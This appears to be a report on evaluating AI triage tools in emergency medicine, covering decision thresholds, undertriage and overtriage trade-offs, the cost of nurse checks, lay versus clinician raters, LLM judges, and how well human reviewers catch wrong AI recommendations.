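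Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the undertriage came from an unstated preference against referring people, and less of it from poor medical knowledge. This is plausible, but the emergencies come from only four vignettes, and the version of ChatGPT Health that failed is no longer available to test. A preference against referral also can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same false alarm rate. Lowering the referral threshold usually adds false alarms, so catching more emergencies without adding any suggests that the original recommendations were partly inconsistent.

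Telling a model what to prioritise doesn't always work. The Claude models' decisions shifted in the requested direction but less than instructed, and those of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely shifted when reasoning was off. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Among patients given a 10% probability of needing emergency care, for example, the share who needed it was not close to 10%. Vickers and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a model whose predictions are divided by ten. It still ranks patients in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer is told his risk is 4% and turns down the biopsy. Yamin and colleagues suggest that each hospital's clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state the ratio they want. The hospital can then look for the threshold that minimises the weighted errors on those cases, even if the model's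 probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right for a crowded city department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public payer. In the biopsy example, the doctor can set the threshold after talking to the patient, because the same man would bear the harm of a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy. In triage, a very low threshold for one patient makes others wait longer. Whoever is responsible for the whole queue, such as the hospital or the body that funds it, should therefore set the threshold rather than leave it at a software company's default.

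### Two tools on 10,030 emergency cases

The comparison by Heerschap and colleagues, led from Duke University, has enough cases to test this on real error rates. In the "LLM tool" below, an LLM, GPT-5.2, does everything. In the "statistical tool", a statistical model chooses the triage level, using a regression to make a first estimate and a decision tree to adjust it for the patient's symptoms.

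Both tools predicted triage levels for 10,030 past emergency visits from the records, without talking to real or simulated patients. The reference standard was the level assigned by the triage nurse. A weakness of this comparison is that the nurse had vital signs that the tools lacked.

| | LLM tool | Statistical tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Same level as the nurse** | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| **Undertriage** | 13.1% | 29.8% |
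| **Overtriage** | 29.5% | 27.4% |

Suppose undertriaging one patient does as much harm as overtriaging w patients. Per 100 patients, the total harm is then 13.1w + 29.5 with the LLM tool and 29.8w + 27.4 with the statistical tool. The LLM tool does less harm whenever w is more than about one-eighth (16.7w > 2.1). Hardly anyone would argue that leaving a sick patient to wait is less than an eighth as bad as seeing someone too early, so a hospital can choose between these two tools without agreeing on the exact value of w.

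Whether either tool is better than having no tool depends on how much worse undertriage is than overtriage. Without a tool, for example, every patient could be assigned to level 2. In this sample, that rule would undertriage only the 1,185 level 1 patients, or 11.8%, and overtriage 39.6%. Compared with the LLM tool, that is 1.3 percentage points less undertriage and 10.1 points more overtriage, so the rule is better if one undertriaged patient counts for more than about eight overtriaged ones. At nine to one, the ratio that corresponds to a 10% threshold, it is slightly better than both tools.

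A department that puts everyone at level 2 has stopped doing triage. The sum comes out this way because it gives every overtriaged patient the same weight, however many there are, and gives a small miss the same weight as a large one. The LLM tool also tends to assign level 2, and its error rates imply that it did so for nearly three-quarters of patients, compared with just under half for the nurses.

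The averages also hide what happened to the sickest patients.

| Nurse's level | Patients | LLM tool: undertriaged | of which by two or more levels | Statistical tool: undertriaged | of which by two or more levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1,185 | 67.1% | 1.9% | 85.1% | 45.1% |
| **2** | 4,872 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 40.2% | 0.2% |
| **3** | 3,930 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

*All percentages are shares of the patients at that level.*

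Both tools undertriaged most of the patients who needed immediate treatment, which the 13.1% figure alone does not show. The LLM tool nearly always put them at level 2, where staff should still see them soon. The statistical tool put 45.1% of them at level 3 or lower.

In one of the 40 longer cases that Heerschap and colleagues ran separately, a man in his sixties had worsening back pain. His record also mentioned leg weakness and loss of bowel control, which together can mean pressure on the spinal nerves. The nurse had put him at level 1. The LLM tool listed a serious spinal cause and chose level 2 in all 20 runs. The statistical tool asked about numbness, leg weakness or bowel function every time, but never registered a yes from the simulated patient. It put him at level 3, with low back pain as the diagnosis.

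Results also varied by complaint. For sudden neurological problems such as a drooping face or slurred speech, undertriage was 26.3% with the LLM tool and 58.3% with the statistical tool. These figures matter more than the overall ones for a hospital that treats many strokes.

These results apply only to fairly sick patients, because every visit in the sample ended in admission. Just 43 patients were at level 4 or 5, and both tools overtriaged all of them. The sample can't show whether either tool could be used safely to send people home, or how much overtriage it would cause in a waiting room where most injuries are minor. The comparison also favors the statistical tool, because the researchers fitted it to the same 10,030 visits.

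### When the choice depends on the weights

Often neither of two tools is better at every reasonable exchange rate between missed patients and false alarms. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, 100 of them critically ill, tool A misses 10 of the critically ill patients and raises 300 false alarms, while tool B misses 25 and raises 150. The table gives each tool's net benefit per 1,000 patients.

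| Threshold | One missed patient counts as | Tool A | Tool B | Everyone urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 19 false alarms | **74.2** | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| **10%** | 9 false alarms | 56.7 | **58.3** | 0 |
| **20%** | 4 false alarms | 15.0 | **37.5** | −125 |

Tool A finds 15 more critical patients than Tool B but raises 150 more false alarms, or ten for each extra patient found. Tool A is the better choice only for people who would accept more than ten false alarms to find one more critical patient. Two committees could therefore read the same test results correctly and buy different tools, because more testing won't settle how many false alarms are acceptable.

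### What the October 2026 meta-analysis adds

Published studies often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of results at a specific threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of models that predict critical illness in adult emergency patients, and found an AUC of 0.874. In each study, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. But the studies differed a lot, and the researchers expect the AUC in a new setting to fall between 0.803 and 0.922.

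A hospital can't use an AUC to choose the threshold t, because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no hospital would use. Ashour and El-Banna therefore made a separate projection from studies that reported results at a stated threshold. They project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits than with standard triage.

These numbers are projections that the researchers calculated from each study's sensitivity and specificity, not counts of observed patients. Where a study didn't report how common critical illness was, they typically assumed 5% to 10%. Under the projection, a department with 200 visits a day would find one more critical patient every one to four days and make one or two extra escalations a day. Depending on which ends of the two ranges belong together, that is between about one and ten false alarms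 for each extra critical patient found. If missing a critical patient is weighted as nine times worse than a false alarm, the benefit outweighs the harm in all but the worst combination.

The projection also assumes that workload rises linearly with the number of errors, so that the hundredth false alarm adds as much work as the first. The queue of five patients waiting for beds suggests that this assumption is wrong. Two extra escalations a day may go unnoticed when a department is half-empty but delay care for somebody with a heart attack when it is full.

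### The time that checking takes

A human check can reduce both undertriage and overtriage, but it takes time, which neither error rate measures. Suppose 24 patients an hour arrive at a busy desk, and one nurse takes three minutes to check each recommendation before it takes effect. The nurse can check only 20 patients an hour, so the backlog grows by four every hour. After three hours, 12 patients are waiting and the next arrival will wait 36 minutes for a check, whereas the Manchester system allows a level 2 patient 10 minutes in total.

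Some departments are far busier than this. One public hospital in Türkiye averages 3,000 emergency visits a day, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*. At three minutes each, checking all of them would require more than six nurses on duty at all times.

The alternative is to check fewer patients. Suppose 240 patients come to the invented desk over ten hours, the tool undertriages 12 of them, and the nurse spots two-thirds of the undertriaged patients she checks. Suppose also that the tool gives a confidence score for each patient, and that nine of the 12 are in the third of patients with the lowest scores.

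| The nurse checks | Checks | Nurse's time | Undertriaged patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 240 | 12 hours | 8 of 12 |
| **A random quarter** | 60 | 3 hours | 2 of 12 |
| **The third the tool is least sure about** | 80 | 4 hours | 6 of 12 |

Checking every case would take one nurse 12 hours, which is longer than a ten-hour shift. If the nurse checks only the third of cases where the tool is least certain, three undertriaged patients are missed because the tool gave them the wrong triage level with high confidence. Checking a random quarter of cases catches the fewest undertriaged patients, but it is the only one of the two smaller samples that can show how often the tool makes such confident mistakes.

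Whether to check everyone again depends on how many checks the hospital would accept to catch one more patient. Checking everyone catches two more patients than checking only the uncertain third, but takes 160 more checks, or four hours of a nurse's time per additional patient caught. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include this work in net benefit. The hospital decides how many patients it would be willing to put through a perfect check to find one case, then subtracts the matching fraction of a case for every patient it checks. If the answer is 50, checking everyone is worth 8 − 240/50, or 3.2 patients, and checking the uncertain third is worth 6 − 80/50, or 4.4. If the answer is 100, checking everyone is worth more, at 5.6 patients compared with 5.2. A hospital might reasonably answer 50 on a busy Monday evening and 100 at four in the morning, when it is quieter. Neither calculation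 accounts for correct triage levels that the nurse changes by mistake.

Some evidence suggests that tools can pick out the easier cases. Bontrup gave decision models only the patient's demographics, main complaint, risk factors and answers to questions about danger signs. The best model reached an AUC of 0.87 and, at a 5% error margin, could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies. Nurses could then spend their time on the other half. Bontrup proposes that the margin should depend on the setting, so someone has to choose it for each one.

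A department can also apply the tool's triage level immediately and have a nurse check it while the patient waits. The check then doesn't delay correctly triaged patients, though it still takes up the nurse's time. This doesn't work when an app or phone line has told the patient to stay at home, because the patient may be asleep by the time someone checks the advice.

### Clinical judgements and value choices

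Clinicians have to supply several of the quantities in this calculation. They must judge how likely the patient is to be critically ill and how much harm another half hour's delay would do, which is a great deal in a heart attack and almost none in a sprained ankle. They must also judge how well treatment works. Vickers and colleagues point out that the more effective the treatment, the lower the threshold should be, because finding the patient does more good. Neither a lay committee member nor a clinician who doesn't know the condition can make these judgments. A manager can, however, measure how many beds are free and how long a check takes.

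Clinical training doesn't answer the question of how many people should wait longer so that one critically ill patient is seen in time. Someone who has waited six hours with a broken wrist may know more about how overtriage affects other patients than the doctor who treated them. But members of the public can't easily choose a threshold t unless clinicians first explain how it would affect patients, for instance that a lower threshold would find one more heart attack a week and make 30 other patients wait an extra 20 minutes.

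The public also has a stake in which patients bear the errors. Basu reports that in the Kaiser audit, Black patients were undertriaged about 19% more often than White patients. The threshold with the best net benefit could preserve or widen that gap, since the formula counts all patients the same way regardless of group. Clinicians and statisticians can measure the gap, but whether to accept a few more errors overall to distribute them more fairly is a value choice.

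When the beds are full, each false alarm does more harm, so by the logic of net benefit a tool's threshold should rise. Yet the ESI handbook warns nurses against choosing a less urgent level because the department is full. Both can be right if the level records only the patient's risk and staff decide separately who gets the next bed. If the threshold moved with the number of free beds, a nurse who saw "level 3" could not tell whether the patient was less sick or the department was busier.

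## How people without clinical training rate AI triage advice

Before a hospital can weigh a triage tool's errors, someone has to find out how good the tool's answers are. One common method is output rating, which means scoring a sample of the answers. Clinicians' time is expensive, so evaluators may want to give this work to students or members of the public.

### Two clinicians and two students

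In the 40-case study by Heerschap and colleagues, two critical care clinicians rated the LLM tool and the statistical tool on all 13 qualities, while two graduate students rated only the six about the conversation with the patient. Each pair first practised on five cases. The table gives their average scores on a scale of 1 to 6.

| | LLM tool: clinicians | LLM tool: students | Statistical tool: clinicians | Statistical tool: students |
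|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical jargon** | 5.83 | 5.58 | 5.00 | 4.30 |
| **Clarity** | 5.98 | 5.70 | 4.96 | 5.30 |
| **Fluency** | 5.88 | 5.24 | 4.60 | 5.15 |
| **Coherence** | 5.76 | 5.50 | 4.31 | 4.95 |
| **Relevance** | 5.91 | 5.72 | 4.28 | 5.35 |
| **User trust** | 5.94 | 5.24 | 4.61 | 3.67 |

*A higher score for jargon means more suitable language.*

Clinicians and students both preferred the LLM tool on all six qualities, but they hardly agreed about individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two groups rank everything in the same order, 0 if their rankings are unrelated and −1 if they rank everything in opposite orders. It was 0.133 for the LLM tool and −0.121 for the statistical tool.

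The students and clinicians differed most in their scores for the statistical tool. The students rated its relevance about a point higher than the clinicians did, but trusted it almost a point less and were more bothered by its jargon. They also trusted the LLM tool less than the clinicians did.

The low correlations are weaker evidence of disagreement between the groups than they appear. The clinicians' scores for the LLM tool were bunched near the top, and the two clinicians gave identical clarity scores in 38 of the 40 cases. When almost every score is a six, the scores vary so little that their correlation with the students' scores would be close to zero even if both groups judged clarity in the same way. The students also disagreed with each other, giving the same score only about 45% of the time. With two raters in each group, the effect of clinical training can't be separated from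 the raters' individual preferences. All four raters also co-wrote the paper, and the clinicians knew which tool had produced each answer.

The students did not score the diagnosis, the triage advice or whether the tool had asked enough questions. This choice reflects an untested assumption that non-clinicians can't judge these things. The clinicians also found them difficult to judge. They gave the LLM tool's triage advice the same score in only seven of the 40 cases, although their scores were within a point of each other in 37.

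### Rating accurate and inaccurate answers

A larger study, which did not involve triage, tested whether lay people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 300 people online for three experiments, reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) and published in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). Participants read health questions from a telemedicine site, each with an answer from a doctor or from GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. Four physicians had already sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. In the second experiment, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

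| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants who called the answer valid** | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| **Trust (1–5)** | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| **Completeness and satisfaction (1–5)** | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher, but still judged 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid, so they would filter out few of them. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their correct ones.

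Some details weaken this result. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so the group includes answers that no physician called wrong. Some of the doctors' answers were hurried and misspelt, which made them easy to match. The accuracy labels may also reflect prejudice against AI. Three of the four physicians who set them scored AI answers well below doctors' answers when they knew the source, while physicians who didn't know it found no significant difference. Lay participants also trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them. Anyone organising output rating should therefore hide the source from both physicians and lay raters.

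GPT-3 is also very old by the standards of this field. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they write at least as fluently, and there is little reason to think lay readers would find the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

### When easy to read and accurate pull apart

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more recent models. Ten lay people and five physicians rated three chatbots' answers to 30 posts from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. None of the raters knew which model had written which answer. The two groups scored different qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

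| | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians: medical accuracy** | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| **Physicians: completeness** | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| **Physicians: appropriate urgency** | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| **Lay people: clear steps to take** | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| **Lay people: trustworthiness** | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| **Lay people: ease of understanding** | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

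The lay raters found the least accurate model the easiest to understand and the most accurate one the hardest. Among ChatGPT's answers, ease of understanding was also negatively correlated with accuracy (−0.368) and completeness (−0.377). A complete answer usually has more conditions and exceptions to read through, which would help explain this pattern, but there was no such link for Claude or Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations of this kind and found eight that were significant, where about two would be expected by chance alone. These data show that easier answers can be less accurate, but not that they usually are.

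The ten lay raters, whose average age was about 25, gave the models similar scores for trustworthiness. Their scores for clear steps separated the models well and put them in the same order as the physicians did, but they rated the model that the physicians liked least as the easiest to read. Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as barely separating the models, which is true of trustworthiness but not of clear steps.

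Lay people trusted answers from ChatGPT and Gemini more when the physicians found them more logically consistent, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.45. For Gemini, trust also rose with medical accuracy (0.47). But trust had no significant link with completeness, appropriate urgency or potential harm, which matter most in triage, for any of the three models. With only 30 answers per model and moderate agreement within each group of raters, the study could easily have missed a weak link.

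### Finding errors instead of giving scores

Another approach is to ask people to mark specific errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, did this with 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, split into short sections. Twenty first-pass annotators and GPT-5 looked for factual errors. General practitioners then decided whether each of 834 sections contained an error, and fact-checkers separately did the same.

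Individual first-pass annotators flagged only 21% of the errors that the general practitioners later confirmed. The general practitioners agreed with 87% of the annotators' flags.

The first-pass annotators included medical professionals, so this was not only a failure of people without medical knowledge. An appendix gives the results by group.

| | AI researchers | Students training for medical jobs | Medical professionals |
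|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators** | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| **Confirmed errors they flagged** | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| **Flags that experts confirmed** | 90% | 89% | 80% |

The medical professionals found the fewest errors. The groups annotated different sections, which were not assigned at random, so a fair test might rank them differently. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals found fewer errors because they could rely on what they already knew, while the researchers and students had to look up at least one source for every answer. If so, looking things up may matter more than a medical qualification for catching false statements. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a clinician who reads a sample quickly will catch its errors.

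The 21% figure depends on how the researchers chose sections for expert review. Almost all were sections where annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. The researchers added 35 sections where they had told a chatbot to insert an error and nobody had found one, but any other error that everyone overlooked would never have reached an expert. This makes the annotators look better than they were, though other features of the study make them look worse. The experts judged 65% of the sections to be wrong at first and 85% after reading the earlier comments, some of which may have been persuasive but incorrect. When two experts judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time.

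People can miss errors when they rate an answer as a whole. The annotators also gave each answer an overall rating, and among short answers with an error in every section, the most common rating was "fully accurate."

### Questions that nobody asked

The first-pass annotators had boxes to tick for incorrect facts and for the wrong degree of certainty, risk or urgency, but no box for missing information, which is often the most dangerous fault in triage.

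Suppose a 29-year-old woman tells a triage app that she has had pain low on one side of her belly since the morning and feels faint when she stands up. The app asks whether she has a fever, whether she has vomited and what she ate yesterday. It then says the most likely cause is a stomach upset and advises her to rest, drink plenty of fluids and see a doctor if she's no better in two days. The message ends with "I hope you feel better soon."

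A lay rater might give this conversation top marks. The questions are all about stomach trouble, the language is plain and the advice is easy to follow. An emergency nurse would notice that the app never asked whether the woman could be pregnant. A pregnancy growing outside the womb can cause these symptoms, and she could bleed to death within the two days. The app also didn't tell her to call an ambulance if she collapsed. The lay rater can't find either omission by reading more carefully, because that requires already knowing what the app should have asked and said.

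The real tools had this weakness. Heerschap and colleagues had clinicians score 13 qualities, and both the LLM tool (5.18) and the statistical tool (4.08) scored lowest on whether they had asked enough questions. In a separate test, the researchers ran five cases of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare and dangerous clotting disorder, through each tool 20 times. The LLM tool named the disorder as the main diagnosis in six of 100 runs, and the statistical tool never did. The researchers think this may be partly because the tools asked too little about bleeding, although doctors normally need blood tests to diagnose the disorder.

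Missing information can look like an answer from the patient. When the statistical tool asked about a symptom that the patient's record didn't mention, the simulated patient had to answer "no". "No" made up 78% of its answers to that tool, and the researchers couldn't tell how many meant the patient really didn't have the symptom. A rater reading the transcript would see careful questions and reassuring answers.

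Physicians also noticed omissions in AI advice on the long-term care of type 2 diabetes. In Chen, Meng and colleagues' *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), seven diabetes specialists rated answers from four AI systems. One pointed out that the systems reliably recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week but often left out warnings for patients with eye or heart disease. The recommendation is good for most patients, so someone without medical training would have no reason to question it. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the way polished language can make an answer seem more authoritative than its medical content warrants.

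Cecil and Freedman's data slightly support the idea that clinicians look for different things. The medical professionals among their first-pass annotators made few comments, but 25% of those comments concerned missing information, compared with 18% of the AI researchers' and 14% of the students'. None of these studies tested the idea directly, for instance by deleting a vital question from a triage conversation and counting how many clinicians and lay people noticed.

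### What lay raters notice

Lay raters can catch problems that clinicians miss. In the 40-case study, clinicians gave the statistical tool's language 5.00 for jargon, while students gave it 4.30. After years of using a term every day, clinicians may no longer recognize it as jargon.

In triage, a word the patient doesn't understand can lead to the wrong urgency level. If an app asks a man with chest pain whether he has "diaphoresis", he may answer no because he doesn't know that it means sweating. A lay rater reading the transcript will notice the unfamiliar word, which a clinician will overlook because the question is the right one to ask and the answer is clear.

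The students' lower trust in both tools may also be worth taking seriously. Two emergency physicians who reviewed the same 40 cases also gave lower trust scores than the critical care clinicians had. The physicians could see the earlier scores, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that the students' doubts didn't come only from ignorance. Lay raters can also judge whether they could act on the advice. For example, a person without a car may see at once that "go to the hospital across town tonight" should also explain how to get there.

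Clinicians notice some of these problems as well. The 21 patients whom Chen and colleagues surveyed gave AI 9.05 out of 10 for convenience but only 5.10 for psychological support and 5.62 for fitting advice to the individual. The specialists, who rated a different set of answers, complained about the same two weaknesses. The patients also showed how much these things mattered to them compared with everything else.

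Lay raters are useful in this way only if they resemble the people who will use the tool. Neither the two graduate students nor the ten mostly young people who rated the forum answers can represent an 80-year-old with poor eyesight and four prescriptions.

### Can an LLM do the rating?

Developers increasingly use LLMs as judges because they can score thousands of answers overnight. Heerschap and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the clinicians' scoring guide, had it rate every case seven times, and kept the middle score. It rated the LLM tool higher overall, as the human raters did, but was stricter, with an average of 4.54 compared with the clinicians' 5.75. It scored jargon very differently from the human raters, giving the LLM tool 3.00 where the clinicians gave 5.83 and the students 5.58. It rated the statistical tool's wording higher, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tried as a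 second judge.

The correlation between GPT-5.2's scores and the clinicians', averaged over the qualities, was about 0.19 for each tool. This overstates their agreement because the researchers ignored minus signs when averaging, so a quality on which GPT-5.2 ranked the answers in the opposite order to the clinicians still counted as agreement. With 40 cases, two unrelated sets of scores would get about 0.13 on this measure. The figures for the students' scores were 0.087 and 0.120, which is no better than chance.

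GPT-5.2 did better on the clinical qualities than on style. Its scores for the statistical tool correlated with the clinicians' at 0.48 for diagnosis, 0.44 for asking enough questions and 0.31 for triage advice. The researchers then showed it the clinicians' corrected versions of the answers, which included the questions the clinicians thought were missing. The correlation rose to 0.73 for triage advice and 0.63 for asking enough questions, but fell to 0.39 for diagnosis.

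This looks promising, but the two clinicians who wrote the corrections also gave the scores that GPT-5.2 was meant to match, so the corrections already gave it much of their thinking. Writing corrections for every case is also the kind of work that an LLM judge is supposed to save. It might still be worthwhile if a hospital could reuse one set of corrected cases each time the developer updates the tool.

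LLMs were much better than individual annotators at finding false statements in Cecil and Freedman's study. GPT-5 flagged 71% of the errors that general practitioners confirmed, compared with 21% for an individual annotator, and the general practitioners agreed with 90% of its flags. The comparison favoured GPT-5 because its flags helped determine which sections the general practitioners reviewed. But nine new runs that did not affect this selection found a median of 67% of the errors, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59%. In an older set of answers, GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that other annotators had checked and passed, and medical experts confirmed errors in 51 of them.

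If Cecil and Freedman had skipped the expert review and trusted only the labels on which all the first-pass annotators agreed, just 2% of GPT-5's flags would have counted as correct. A hospital could easily have concluded that GPT-5 mostly raised false alarms, when most of the flags counted as wrong had identified errors that people missed. Testing an LLM judge against hurried human ratings can therefore make a good judge look useless.

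On these figures, an LLM can do a useful first search for false statements, and a clinician can then check what it flags. It can't replace the clinician's score for triage advice. GPT-5's good results also don't show that it would notice that the app never asked the pregnancy question, because GPT-5 was told to look for factual problems in one section at a time and to accept that the rest of the answer might be elsewhere.

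## Clinical knowledge and catching a wrong recommendation

In case review, unlike output rating, the reviewer must either accept the tool's recommendation or override it. A good reviewer overrides the wrong recommendations and accepts the correct ones. Counting only the errors caught would measure half of this skill, because a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch every error.

### Case review as signal detection

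Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures both halves together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. For a triage reviewer, it starts from two rates:

- **Hit rate (H):** the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides.
- **False alarm rate (F):** the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides.

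A false alarm here is the reviewer's mistaken override, not a patient whom the tool wrongly marks as urgent.

Imagine that every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap, and the reviewer overrides whenever the doubt passes a certain limit. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct recommendations, two numbers describe the reviewer:

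d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the reviewer's average doubt for wrong recommendations and for correct ones. If d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The criterion c describes how much doubt the reviewer needs before overriding. The reviewer leans towards accepting recommendations if c is positive and towards overriding them if it is negative.

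Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 130 are wrong, an error rate close to the undertriage rate of the LLM tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested. Reviewer A has an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.10. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. The table compares Reviewer A with two others.

| | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 130) | Correct recommendations overridden (of 870) | Wrong levels after review |
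|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reviewer** | – | – | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| **Reviewer A** | 1.53 | 0.51 | 78 | 87 | 139 |
| **Reviewer B, who defers more** | 1.53 | 1.00 | 53 | 34 | 111 |
| **Reviewer C, who knows more** | 2.50 | 0.51 | 100 | 34 | 64 |

*The last column assumes that whoever overrides a wrong recommendation then picks the right level.*

Reviewer A catches 60% of the errors but still leaves more wrong triage levels than if nobody had checked, because A also overrides some correct recommendations, which are much more common than wrong ones. Reviewer B misses 25 more errors than A but makes 53 fewer mistaken overrides, about two for each extra error missed. If the tool's errors are all undertriage and the mistaken overrides are all overtriage, a hospital should still prefer A if it considers one undertriaged patient worse than about two overtriaged ones. Reviewer C makes as few mistaken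 overrides as B and catches almost twice as many errors.

In real triage, a nurse using a five-level scale can correctly reject level 3 and then choose level 4 for a patient who should have been at level 2. A reviewer may also be good at spotting undertriage but poor at spotting overtriage, so a hospital would want H and F for each type of error.

### What knowledge and deference might each change

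A plausible hypothesis is that clinical knowledge raises d′, while deference to the software raises c. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with diabetes reports nausea, sweating and an aching jaw, and the tool recommends level 4. An emergency nurse will doubt this, because people with diabetes can have heart attacks without chest pain. A lay reviewer may feel no more doubt than about any other level 4 patient, and being more willing to overrule the software would not help that reviewer tell her case from the others.

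The nurse might also doubt the recommendation but accept level 4 anyway, perhaps because the software is usually right or the queue is long. This is automation bias, since the nurse has evidence that the recommendation is wrong. The lay reviewer accepts level 4 because they don't know enough about diabetes to doubt it, though the patient waits just as long. Courses and prompts meant to reduce automation bias may help the nurse act on a doubt, but they can't give the lay reviewer the knowledge to have one.

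An experiment can separate the two causes only if it measures what people do both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### Lay people and persuasive explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports large experiments of this kind on skin diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 under a new title. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical backgrounds each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every image both with and without AI help. The AI was right about ten of each person's images and wrong about two.

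Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, a written explanation from an LLM, or nothing more. AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
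|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis and confidence only** | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| **Heat map** | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| **Similar images** | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| **LLM explanation** | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This suggests that the explanations raised c without changing d′, and a rough calculation supports that. If unaided accuracy was 69.7% in every group, both on images the AI got right and on those it got wrong, d′ was 0.91 with the diagnosis alone and 0.92 with the LLM explanation, while c rose from 0.33 to 0.50. The images the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too, but assuming an unaided accuracy of 60% on those images gives the same pattern.

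The LLM explanations still gave the best average result because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they beat showing the diagnosis alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the type of explanation that makes errors hardest to catch. This could be a bad choice for a triage tool, because some of the few wrong recommendations may be for the patients who need care most urgently.

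The difference between explanations is less certain than the overall effect of wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the LLM explanation reduced performance by 4.8 points more than the bare diagnosis did, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

A separate image model made the diagnoses, and the LLM, an older model called GPT-4V, had to explain each one whether it was right or wrong. The image model classified one irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. This was true of the mole and is a standard warning sign, so it made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. The statistical tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested divides the work in the same way.

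When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, so asking lay reviewers how sure they are would not solve the problem.

### Physicians and medical students

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice did a harder task. For each photograph, they typed up to three possible diagnoses. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the rest showed one of 30 other common conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

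Wrong AI advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu attributes the difference to experts checking the AI's explanation against what they already know. For less experienced users, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

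This fits the hypothesis that knowledge raises d′, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the lay people and physicians did different tasks. A guesser has a 50% chance of being right when choosing between two answers, but almost no chance when naming a disease from a photograph. The researchers warn against comparing the two experiments directly.

The physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by the 21.1 points that lay people lost when the AI was wrong. A physician who would have misdiagnosed an image anyway can follow bad advice without lowering their score.

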